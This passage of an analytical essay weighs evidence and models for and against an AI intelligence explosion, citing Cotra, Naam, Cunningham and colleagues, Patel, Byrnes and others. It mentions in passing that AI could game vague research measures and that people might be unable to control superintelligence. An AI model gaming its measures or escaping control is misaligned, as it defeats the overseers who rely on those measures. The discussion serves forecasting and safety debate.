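The next step is from algorithms to researchers. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula. Speeding up labour fourfold then speeds up algorithmic progress only twofold, so the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. This gives a range of four to nine. The result depends heavily on the assumed share:

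| Labour's share of research | Labour speed-up for 2 times the algorithmic progress | Labour speed-up for 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Half (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 9 |
| One-third | 8 | 27 |

If compute were a tighter bottleneck, with a ρ of −1 and equal weights in Forethought's formula, no amount of extra labour could more than double algorithmic progress. If AI labour really did triple algorithmic progress, that would be evidence against such a tight bottleneck, unless Anthropic also had more compute for its experiments than the earlier trend would have provided.

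Finally, Cotra adjusts for the ideas Anthropic has already used up. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and compute offset the increasing difficulty of research. At the faster pace, Anthropic uses up ideas sooner, while its human workforce still grows at roughly the old rate. AI has to make up the difference, so the speed-up needed today is larger than it was at the start. Cotra suggests about tenfold, though she says substantially more or less is plausible. The adjustment should be smaller if the acceleration began only recently or if ideas run out slowly.

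Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure of tenfold. This is only weak support, because self-reports are not measurements and other reasonable assumptions would have produced very different numbers. A tenfold speed-up in her sense is also more demanding than having ten times as many staff. It is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Extra staff would duplicate work and spend time coordinating, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring, however many people it added.

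If she is right, the hard-to-specify work that Narayanan expects people to keep doing is either a small part of AI research or something AI already helps people do faster. If a tenth of the labour had to happen at human speed, researchers could never work more than ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly.

Cotra thinks the speed-up could compound, and that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. Her arithmetic alone does not establish this, because she estimates how much AI helps today but not how much more the next model will help. In her figures, a tenfold increase in labour also goes with only a doubling in overall progress, which implies a lot of damping. Two months earlier, Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but were probably approaching it.

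*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) suggests another reason to extrapolate carefully. In its model, better AI both gets more research out of each chip and shortens the list of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks complement each other, extra AI labour on some adds less and less while progress on the rest is limited by people. Progress could therefore accelerate sharply as the list shrinks. Once the list was empty, this boost would end, and further acceleration would depend on r. A company halfway through automating its research might therefore mistake a temporary boost for an explosion.

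### Software, chip design and chip production

The calculations for fixed compute apply only to an explosion through software. AI could also help design better chips or produce more of them, and the extra compute would support more AI workers and larger experiments.

Software has the shortest delay, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately. Training a new model takes longer, sometimes three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving the same model after its main training, or train new ones faster with more efficient methods, but they don't know how far this would go. If every new model still took three months to train, progress could accelerate only if each one brought a bigger improvement than the one before.

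AI might also shorten the time it takes to design a chip, but companies still have to manufacture and install the chip before it helps with research. Increasing chip production can take even longer, since it may require new factories, equipment and sources of power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that these delays grow with the scale of the project. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to eventually cause an "industrial explosion", in which industry expands at a rapidly increasing rate.

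These slower kinds of feedback matter most if compute turns out to limit software progress, because more chips would raise that limit and allow acceleration to continue. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson, Houlden and two economists in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. An explosion could therefore still happen if software progress slowed, but construction and manufacturing would probably spread it over years instead of months.

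### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

The growth model assumes that AI can eventually do all the research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this could happen soon, mainly because of what AI has done in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

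In 2024, models struggled with high-school mathematics competitions. The next year they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, rather than the understanding that mathematicians seek. The companies can therefore benefit from trying a long list of narrow ideas.

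His main historical example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its central technique, attention, already existed. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, persistence and an ability to connect existing ideas might have been enough to invent it, and current AI has both. But a successful idea is much easier to recognise in hindsight than it was at the time, among all the other ideas people could have tried.

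People disagree about how much of AI research a computer can check. Cindy Wu objected on X that researchers have to define a measure before AI can improve on it, and that turning vague goals into measures that AI cannot game is most of the work. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist. For example, researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

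Patel also expects AI to take over much of the work on training data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This supports his view for general training on text, but is weaker evidence for fields such as medicine, where models may still have to learn from use.

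Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He argues that AI could likewise be excellent at AI research while still poor at most other work, and then use that skill to build systems without those weaknesses. He expects this to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. As evidence that narrow advances can spread, he points out that researchers first built the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. But people chose those methods and adapted them to new uses, so these examples are better evidence that good ideas can generalise than that AI will find such ideas alone.

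### How soon its supporters expect it

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, recently joined OpenAI's board, and earlier helped to invent the training method that made chatbots follow instructions. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He thinks people would have very little chance of controlling such systems. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he explains that automating AI development could rapidly increase both the quality and the quantity of research labour. The simple growth model covers quantity directly, but it can represent better ideas only as more of the same labour.

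Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier that month, including the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this change was in the right direction. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default.

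Supporters and sceptics are sometimes closer in their views than their central forecasts suggest. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) introduces a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, whose work on explosive economic growth came up earlier. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, puts the chance at about 20%.

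## The view that progress will stay fast without running away

Some people accept that AI already helps to build better AI, and expect it to help more each year, but think the effect is too weak to sustain itself. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who foresaw the solar and battery booms, estimated in September 2026 that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

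Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement". In *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), he describes AI mainly as a tool that will let companies keep up their pace even as the cost of each advance rises exponentially. He quotes Richard Ngo, who expects no superintelligence within eight years but expects things to move so fast that it will feel as if the people with the shortest timelines were right.

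### The calculation behind Naam's estimate

Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), in which Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists ask when better AI would be enough to accelerate AI progress without any growth in staff or chips. They follow an improvement around the loop in three steps.

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
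| Research improves algorithms | 1% more research effort makes algorithms 1% more efficient | Algorithmic efficiency, staff and experiment compute each grew about threefold a year |
| Better algorithms raise capability | A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points on the ECI | A line fitted to models' ECI scores and training compute |
| More capable AI adds research effort | One ECI point adds about 9% | Anthropic engineers' reports of a fourfold speed-up over 16 points |

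The authors first set the returns to research, r, at 1. For the second step, they plot each model's ECI score against the logarithm of its training compute. The slope implies that ten times the compute adds about 15 points. They then assume that better algorithms raise the score exactly as extra compute does.

The third step is the least certain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Anthropic's engineers later reported working four times as fast, or about 9% faster per point. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points, which adds about 0.6% to research effort, which improves algorithms by another 0.6%. Because each improvement leads to a smaller one, progress would slow if the company stopped adding people and chips. For progress to keep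 its pace without them, each point would have to add about 15% to research effort.

On these figures, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be, a much smaller gap than Naam's. But the fourfold speed-up applies only to people's work, and research also needs compute. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The next table adjusts for both problems, using the Cobb-Douglas formula from the last section, and shows how many times stronger the loop would have to be.

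| Labour's share of research | If AI makes staff 4 times as productive | If AI makes staff twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Half | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| One-third | 5.3 | 10.7 |

Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share, the gap is close to Naam's range, though other combinations of inputs would also produce it.

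Different assumptions can also close the gap. The authors assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. With that estimate, and research effort still growing threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop from 15% to about 7% per point, below the 9% they calculated. That 9% is an average over 16 points, so it may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last six points, each would have added about 26%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing.

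The fitted line may also use the wrong variables. It relates scores to compute, while the loop depends on how scores respond to better algorithms. The two relationships could differ, because there is evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. The ECI also measures general ability, so a model could become much better at AI research without gaining many points. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

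A feedback loop that is too weak to run away can still speed up progress. Suppose each gain leads to another half as large. Together, the gains add up to twice the first one. If staff and chips kept growing at their old rates, algorithmic progress would eventually settle at about twice its old pace. If each gain were instead 80% as large as the one before, progress would settle at five times its old pace. Naam's estimate implies a figure of only 10% to 20%, which would make progress just 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast.

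### When half the work cannot go faster

The strength of the loop can also change as AI improves, because some parts of research may be much harder to speed up than others. Suppose a project takes ten days of planning experiments, writing code and interpreting results, plus ten days of running the experiments on computers. If AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take ten days, so it would go only twice as fast.

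This assumes that the team keeps working in the same way. Once planning and analysis take almost no time, the team could do far more of both so that it needs fewer experiments. If it needed only half as many, the project would take five days and the speed-up would be fourfold. If it could learn the same things from small experiments that take one day in total, the speed-up would be twentyfold. How much a bottleneck matters therefore depends on how far researchers can reorganise their work around the tasks that have become fast.

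### Computing power and training time

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* observes that sceptics often focus on hardware. If computing power for experiments were the bottleneck, a company could use far more AI labour and get little more research done. Some data from OpenAI fit this pattern. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports that, per researcher, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That is about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens. The comparison leaves out any improvement in the experiments, and a shortage of good ideas could produce the same numbers.

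Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an easy way to find out more is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If compute is the bottleneck, doubling the researchers should help very little, and doubling the compute should help almost as much as doubling both.

Researchers could respond to a compute shortage by looking for methods that work well in small training runs. The evidence that algorithms have mostly improved at large scale seems to count against this. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until the company had more compute. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the evidence, which is that companies had little reason to look for methods suited to small runs because they were expanding their compute. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips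 would have a strong reason to look for such methods.

Training time is a separate limit, because a company with plenty of chips still has to wait for a run to finish. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* focuses on the "generation time", the time one trip around the loop takes. Suppose each new generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and takes half as long to build, starting at six months. The generations would take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, so infinitely many would fit into one year. If no generation can take less than a month, the acceleration ends at the fourth, and capability then doubles every month.

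On this view, measurements would show the time between new models shrinking and then levelling off, while each model improved on the last by about the same proportion. Progress could still be fast, since twelve doublings a year would multiply capability by about 4,000. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Noah Smith, who published Naam's essays on his blog, doubts that AI safety debates should centre on an explosion, because he thinks AI will soon be far beyond people in most respects even without one.

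### Ideas that get harder to find

If good ideas are running out, each further gain in capability should take more research. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found this pattern in AI, where progress has accelerated but each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, however, that improvements can arrive faster even while they require more and more work, because more contributors can work in parallel and build on shared results. The increase in work therefore does not show that progress will slow down. As in the growth model, the useful comparison is between the growth of research effort and the growth of progress.

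Experiments with AI agents give more direct evidence of diminishing returns. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare them to apple pickers who quickly strip the lowest branches. Human programmers kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

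The case for an explosion relies heavily on running millions of copies of a model in parallel. Naam argues that this mostly gets answers sooner, and that on difficult problems, adding copies soon helps much less and may eventually stop helping. But his evidence comes from today's models, and a better model might solve problems that more copies of a current one can't.

Some improvements also have a fixed ceiling. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. AI could produce a burst of progress by exhausting improvements like this, after which progress would slow. To distinguish a burst from lasting acceleration, researchers would need to know which kinds of algorithm AI is improving and how much further each can improve.

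### Data and feedback from the real world

Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Filtering bad text out of a training set may help only once, but new exercises for models to practise on could keep helping, and AI might learn to design them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the case for a fast takeoff, in which AI produces the data and learning environments for its successors and eventually finds a way to learn as efficiently as people do.

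If data were the bottleneck, progress would become more uneven. Models would improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can set unlimited problems and mark the answers, and slowly at work where feedback comes from patients, customers or machinery. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in such narrow abilities than in all areas. The acceleration could still spread, because a system that was good only at improving algorithms might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help in every field where data are scarce.

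There is also evidence against a general shortage. In a 2024 study cited by the same paper, Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data.

### Research that is hard to check

Lambert's first objection in his earlier essay *Lossy self-improvement* is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. He expects the cycle of designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster soon, but not the work of forming hypotheses and building intuition. People would then be limited by how fast they can understand the results.

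AI researchers disagree about how long this limit will last. In a podcast interview that Lambert summarises, Charlie O'Neill estimated that it will take five to ten years for AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive, because they have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next. John Schulman estimated about two years. Cotra's estimate in the last section implies that Anthropic's researchers may already be ten times as productive.

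If judgement were the bottleneck, researchers would spend a growing share of their time choosing problems and assessing results. Models would also need human help much sooner in real research than in tests with automatic marking. Naam reports that OpenAI's models needed help on much shorter research tasks than people had expected from their coding scores. But Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026. The company's 2025 models did so 50% of the time. The models' judgement may therefore be improving too, at least on the individual decisions that Anthropic could compare.

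Patel answers several of these objections in his November discussion. One reader who uses AI at work every day said he was not seeing anything like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything, but thinks AI research is an exception. Besides the checkable tests of prediction and video games described earlier, he suggests testing how quickly a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He expects real breakthroughs to show up on many such measures at once, which would make it harder for AI to succeed by gaming one of them.

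This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can measure progress in AI, but the measurements can take a lot of compute and time. A computer can often check a finished proof quickly, while testing a new training method requires training a model with it. The more Patel relies on tests like these, the more his argument depends on compute and training time. How much this would slow AI down depends on whether tests on small models are reliable, which the last section left open.

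### What is the "self" that improves?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the technology writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) questions the idea of self-improvement by asking what the "self" is. A model does not decide alone what counts as better, because training needs some signal to stand in for human judgement, such as a program that marks answers right or wrong. A model that improves on that signal gets better at whatever the signal measures, which may not include the abilities it would need to design its successor.

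He compares a closed loop to a microphone near its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes a howl. Many copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas, and improvement needs variety. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they did not use feedback or abandon approaches that had clearly failed.

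Salvaggio's objection is strongest against a model that learns only from its own output. AI companies also get new information from experiments, whose results can contradict what both the model and the researchers expected. The growth models also do not require a "self", only that better AI leads to more research, whether the improving system is one model or a company with thousands of employees. But his question matters for speed, because a system that includes people who choose the goals and notice dead ends can improve only as fast as those people can do that work.

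### Evidence since Naam's essay

One of Naam's arguments in September was that there was no sign yet of acceleration. METR's finding, published on 5 November, that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, counts against this argument. Naam had called his estimate tentative and said people should revise it as data arrived. His October follow-up, which included predictions about newly released Anthropic data, also came out before METR's report. When Smith summarised the debate on 20 November, he set the report against Naam's two posts and mentioned no reply from Naam.

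METR used Anthropic's internal capability index and data that the company has not published, so outsiders cannot simply put the result into Naam's calculation. Taken at face value, a doubling suggests a stronger loop than he estimated. In the simple arithmetic above, progress settles at twice its old pace when about half of each gain feeds back into further progress, while Naam's figure implies 10% to 20%. A loop of that strength would still not sustain itself. But if Anthropic's pace is still rising, the loop could be stronger than the doubling suggests.

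## The view that a different kind of AI is still to come

Several well-known researchers think today's language models lack something that more data and computing power will not supply, and that a different kind of AI will have it. The debate over feedback loops, by contrast, mostly assumes that better AI will mean better language models. If the researchers are right, a trend line fitted to language models could overestimate progress over the next few years and greatly underestimate it after that.

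### What today's models may lack

Most of a language model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. The model can still use new information in its context window, the text it can process at once. But *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that everything the model learns this way is lost when the conversation ends.

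Patel has argued for a year and a half that this inability to learn on the job makes models less productive. In an earlier essay he described a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a company could easily train a model to do that. Patel's point was that a human worker doesn't need a separate training programme for each small part of the job, or for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides.

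David Silver and Richard Sutton instead criticize language models for learning mainly from what people have written. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that new AI agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. Silver's later program AlphaZero already did this for board games, starting with only the rules and playing against itself.

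Their proposal overlaps with what companies already do. *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) reports that it builds on AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, and companies now train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Silver and Sutton want experience to become the main source of knowledge, and both have since left to pursue this. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round. That shows investors take the idea seriously, but not that it works.

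Sutton has founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. The founders think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its picture of the world. They want to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

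Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, thinks AI needs a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to its own actions. LeCun wants it to predict in abstract terms and ignore details that nobody could foresee, much as a driver predicts where a cyclist will go without predicting how each leaf on the road will move. The system could then compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that works on world models. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning, though not language models.

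Robots should be a good test of LeCun's view because they have to deal with the physical world. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulators. If that produces reliable household robots, the case for a new design will be much weaker.

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects the most radical change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million similar units and seems to use much the same learning method throughout. The instructions for building a brain must fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with that one design have invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes thinks an AI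 with a similar learning method could learn a new job as a person does, without anyone adapting it to each industry.

### Can a model learn without changing its weights?

Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau. He dropped the word in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (February 2026), because even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He also admitted that he would probably have been surprised by how much models can now do. He still says they cannot keep building new concepts on other new concepts, as human mathematicians have done for centuries, unless their weights change.

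Byrnes explains why with a thought experiment in the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026). Suppose a company trains a model on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. It then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the context window and asks the model to go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail. The model runs the text through a fixed number of layers of calculation to produce each word. It cannot understand eigenvectors until it understands matrix multiplication, so it would have to work through the whole chain of ideas within those layers, then do so again for the next word. A student could learn the subject in weeks or months, because her brain changes as she reads.

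A critic in the same discussion replies that the model could write notes to itself. Each note carries the result of one pass into the next, so the model can take many more steps in a row than it has layers. Reinforcement learning could also teach it which explanations help most. Byrnes answers that a model that doesn't understand the textbook won't understand its own notes either. Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote. The critic also doubts that automating AI research would require this much new theory, since models already learn the relevant mathematics and programming in training.

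Longer context windows might make the question less important. In *The next paradigm* (June 2026), Patel cites the common claim that new employees take six months to become useful, and asks what would happen if a model could hold six months of work in its context. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

Other researchers are trying to update the model's weights. A common obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model learned earlier. Sutton calls this "totally curable". In February 2026 the company Sakana AI published a method that turns a document into a small weight update almost instantly, but Byrnes does not count it as real continual learning.

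Companies can also train a new model on what the previous one learned. A commenter on the Byrnes interview imagines a million copies of a model each gathering a week of experience, and the next model learning from that experience a month later. Byrnes expects that mistakes would get into the training data and lead to more mistakes, until the models got worse. This is a danger when nobody checks the data, but less of one in programming and mathematics, where a computer can remove many of the errors before training.

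### How a new method could cause a sudden jump

A new method could raise AI's level of capability, its rate of growth, or both. Suppose a capability score has been rising by 10 points a year. The table shows how many points AI would gain after the arrival of a new method that added 20 points at once, doubled the growth rate, or did both.

| Years later | Old trend continues | One-off jump | Double the growth rate | Both |
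|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

A one-off jump and a doubled growth rate give the same score after two years, but after four the doubled growth rate is 20 points ahead. A cheaper way to train models would mainly cause a jump. A way for models to learn from use could raise the growth rate, because what every working copy learned would carry over to the next version.

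A new method could produce a very large jump because companies already own so much computing power. If it needed only a thousandth of the compute for the same result, a company that ran it on all its existing chips would gain as much as if its compute had suddenly grown a thousandfold. In the last section's fitted line, ten times the compute adds about 15 points on the ECI, so a thousandfold gain would add about 45. That is almost three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This figure is only an illustration, because the line describes language models and a new method might gain more or less from extra compute. Alexander observes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. Companies have now done that work, so the next method might not face the same delay.

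Byrnes expects an even sharper change. He guesses that training a brain-like AI with human-level ability would take about one gaming graphics card, and that data centres could then run hundreds of millions of copies. He thinks that once the method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research, which a hundred researchers could do in under four months. The jump would not require recursive self-improvement, and neither benchmark scores nor the construction of data centres would give much warning. He guesses that this will probably happen between 2030 and 2050. The LEAP experts' median for AGI, if it arrives this century, is also 2050, so he differs from them more on how suddenly it would come than on when.

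The most detailed reply is in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, where a critic expects the first version of any new method to be weak and inefficient. Companies would combine it with language models and run it on very large clusters, so AI would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes compares language models to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo. The critic points out that this comparison implies that language models will automate a lot of human work first, and that the new method will then take a year or two and enormous amounts of compute.

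Go offers some support to both sides. In one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player to better than the best in 25 hours. But the critic estimates that going from skilled human play to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much compute, if the program made the best use of it at each stage. The critic also expects AI in general, at the level of top humans, to gain less than Go programs did from each tenfold increase in compute. At the rate the critic suggests, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute. The sudden jump Byrnes describes therefore depends on his guess that the method would be extremely efficient from the start.

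If Silver and Sutton are right, the change might also be slower than we would predict from compute alone. An agent can play millions of games of Go in a simulator, but it would have to wait five years to find out whether a medical treatment works over that period. Many copies of the agent could pool what they learn, which people cannot do directly, but they would still have to wait for each result.

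### How often AI methods change

Alexander uses the time since the last big change to estimate when the next one might come. He applies Lindy's law, which assumes that something that has lasted for a given time has an even chance of lasting that long again. If the last change of a given size was t years ago, the chance of another within x years is x ÷ (t + x). The table applies this formula from 2026, using his dates.

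| Last change of this size | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within | Chance within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 8 months | 2 years | 67% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 31% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 20% |

Alexander concludes that people who think AGI needs another idea as big as the transformer should still give AGI a 25% chance of arriving within about three years. But the rule only estimates the chance that a comparable idea will arrive, and that idea might not be the one AGI needs. If there were an even chance that it was the right idea, the 31% in the table would fall to about 15%. The rule also relies on a list of breakthroughs drawn up in hindsight. Alexander thinks the rule is too cautious, since far more people now work on AI and AI is beginning to help them.

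Past changes of method affected measured progress in very different ways. In 2012 a deep neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest, with an error rate of about 16%. The 2011 winner's rate was about 26%, only two points lower than the 2010 winner's. By 2015 the winning rate was below 4%, so deep learning brought both an immediate drop in errors and faster improvement afterwards. Hinton, LeCun and a few others had worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field doubted them, but they did not know when their approach would succeed. LeCun's record is a good reason to take his present dissent seriously, but it is not decisive, because Hinton's record is just as good and he co-wrote the recent case for an intelligence explosion.

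The transformer seemed much less dramatic when it appeared in 2017. It beat earlier translation systems by a modest margin and cost less to train. Patel noted that researchers already knew its central technique. Its larger effects took several years to appear, as companies trained bigger models. Byrnes cites measurements from 2020 in which transformers and an older design improve along different curves as compute grows.

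OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Researchers had known since 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, so part of the idea was public. But few outsiders could know how much models would gain from being trained to do this. Epoch AI later estimated that the best ECI scores had risen nearly twice as fast since about April 2024 as before. This apparent break in the trend came five months before o1's release, so either the estimated date is slightly off or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

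*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a reason to expect the gains from reinforcement learning to fade. In ordinary training, a model learns from every token. In reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, it may produce thousands or even millions of tokens and then learn only whether its answer was right. Longer tasks therefore require more computation for each piece of feedback. The results of 2026 suggest that this inefficiency has not yet stopped progress, at least in mathematics and programming.

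None of these three changes took AI from apparently irrelevant to superhuman in all fields within months. They support a faster trend or a moderate jump more than they support the change Byrnes expects.

### Do trend lines already include new methods?

Progress in AI has always depended partly on new inventions, so a trend fitted to the past already includes their effects. Alexander argues that new methods have mostly kept progress going after older ones stopped benefiting from scale. He expects that if language models stalled, companies would spend a few confused months trying ideas they already had, and then progress would resume where it left off. A forecaster could therefore extend the current trend without knowing which method would sustain it.

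This argument is most convincing for inventions that come along every few years. METR's data on time horizons begin with models from 2019, so they cover the arrival of reasoning models but not the invention of the transformer or the breakthrough in deep learning. The trend in those data is weak evidence about changes that happen once a decade.

Large AI companies also adopt new ideas quickly. Within six months of o1's release, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had all released reasoning models. Quick adoption makes it harder for one company to stay far ahead, but it could make a jump across the industry sharper, because the leading companies would all start running the new method on their chips at about the same time.

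Current methods have also overcome several supposed limits. In the February interview, Byrnes attributed AI's success at olympiad mathematics partly to the tens of thousands of similar problems with published solutions. By November, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and, as Williams noted, a mathematician had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Neither of these Millennium Prize problems had an existing solution to copy. Byrnes's narrower claim is that he doubts models can keep building on new concepts for months or years. These results do not refute it, because each solved a single, well-defined problem. Better tests would be whether a model can master a complicated programming language that someone has developed privately for a year, or found a company and bring it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

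Patel now expects AI to build the systems that can learn on the job, which connects the search for a new method to the case for an intelligence explosion. Byrnes doubts that language models will find the new method by themselves, and expects them to be useful research tools, like search engines and software libraries. In 2025 he compared the missing method to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which might be simple even though a million-dollar prize had not produced one. A language model has since helped to find that proof, so models may also help to find new learning methods, and the next one could arrive much sooner than the historical gaps suggest.

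## Have forecasts of AI progress been too low?

One reason to expect more from AI than most forecasters do is that they have repeatedly underestimated its progress. If they are still making the same mistake, today's survey medians are probably too low. This argument doesn't depend on any theory about feedback loops or new methods.

### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores AI models would get on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems by June 2022, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model then solved about 50%.

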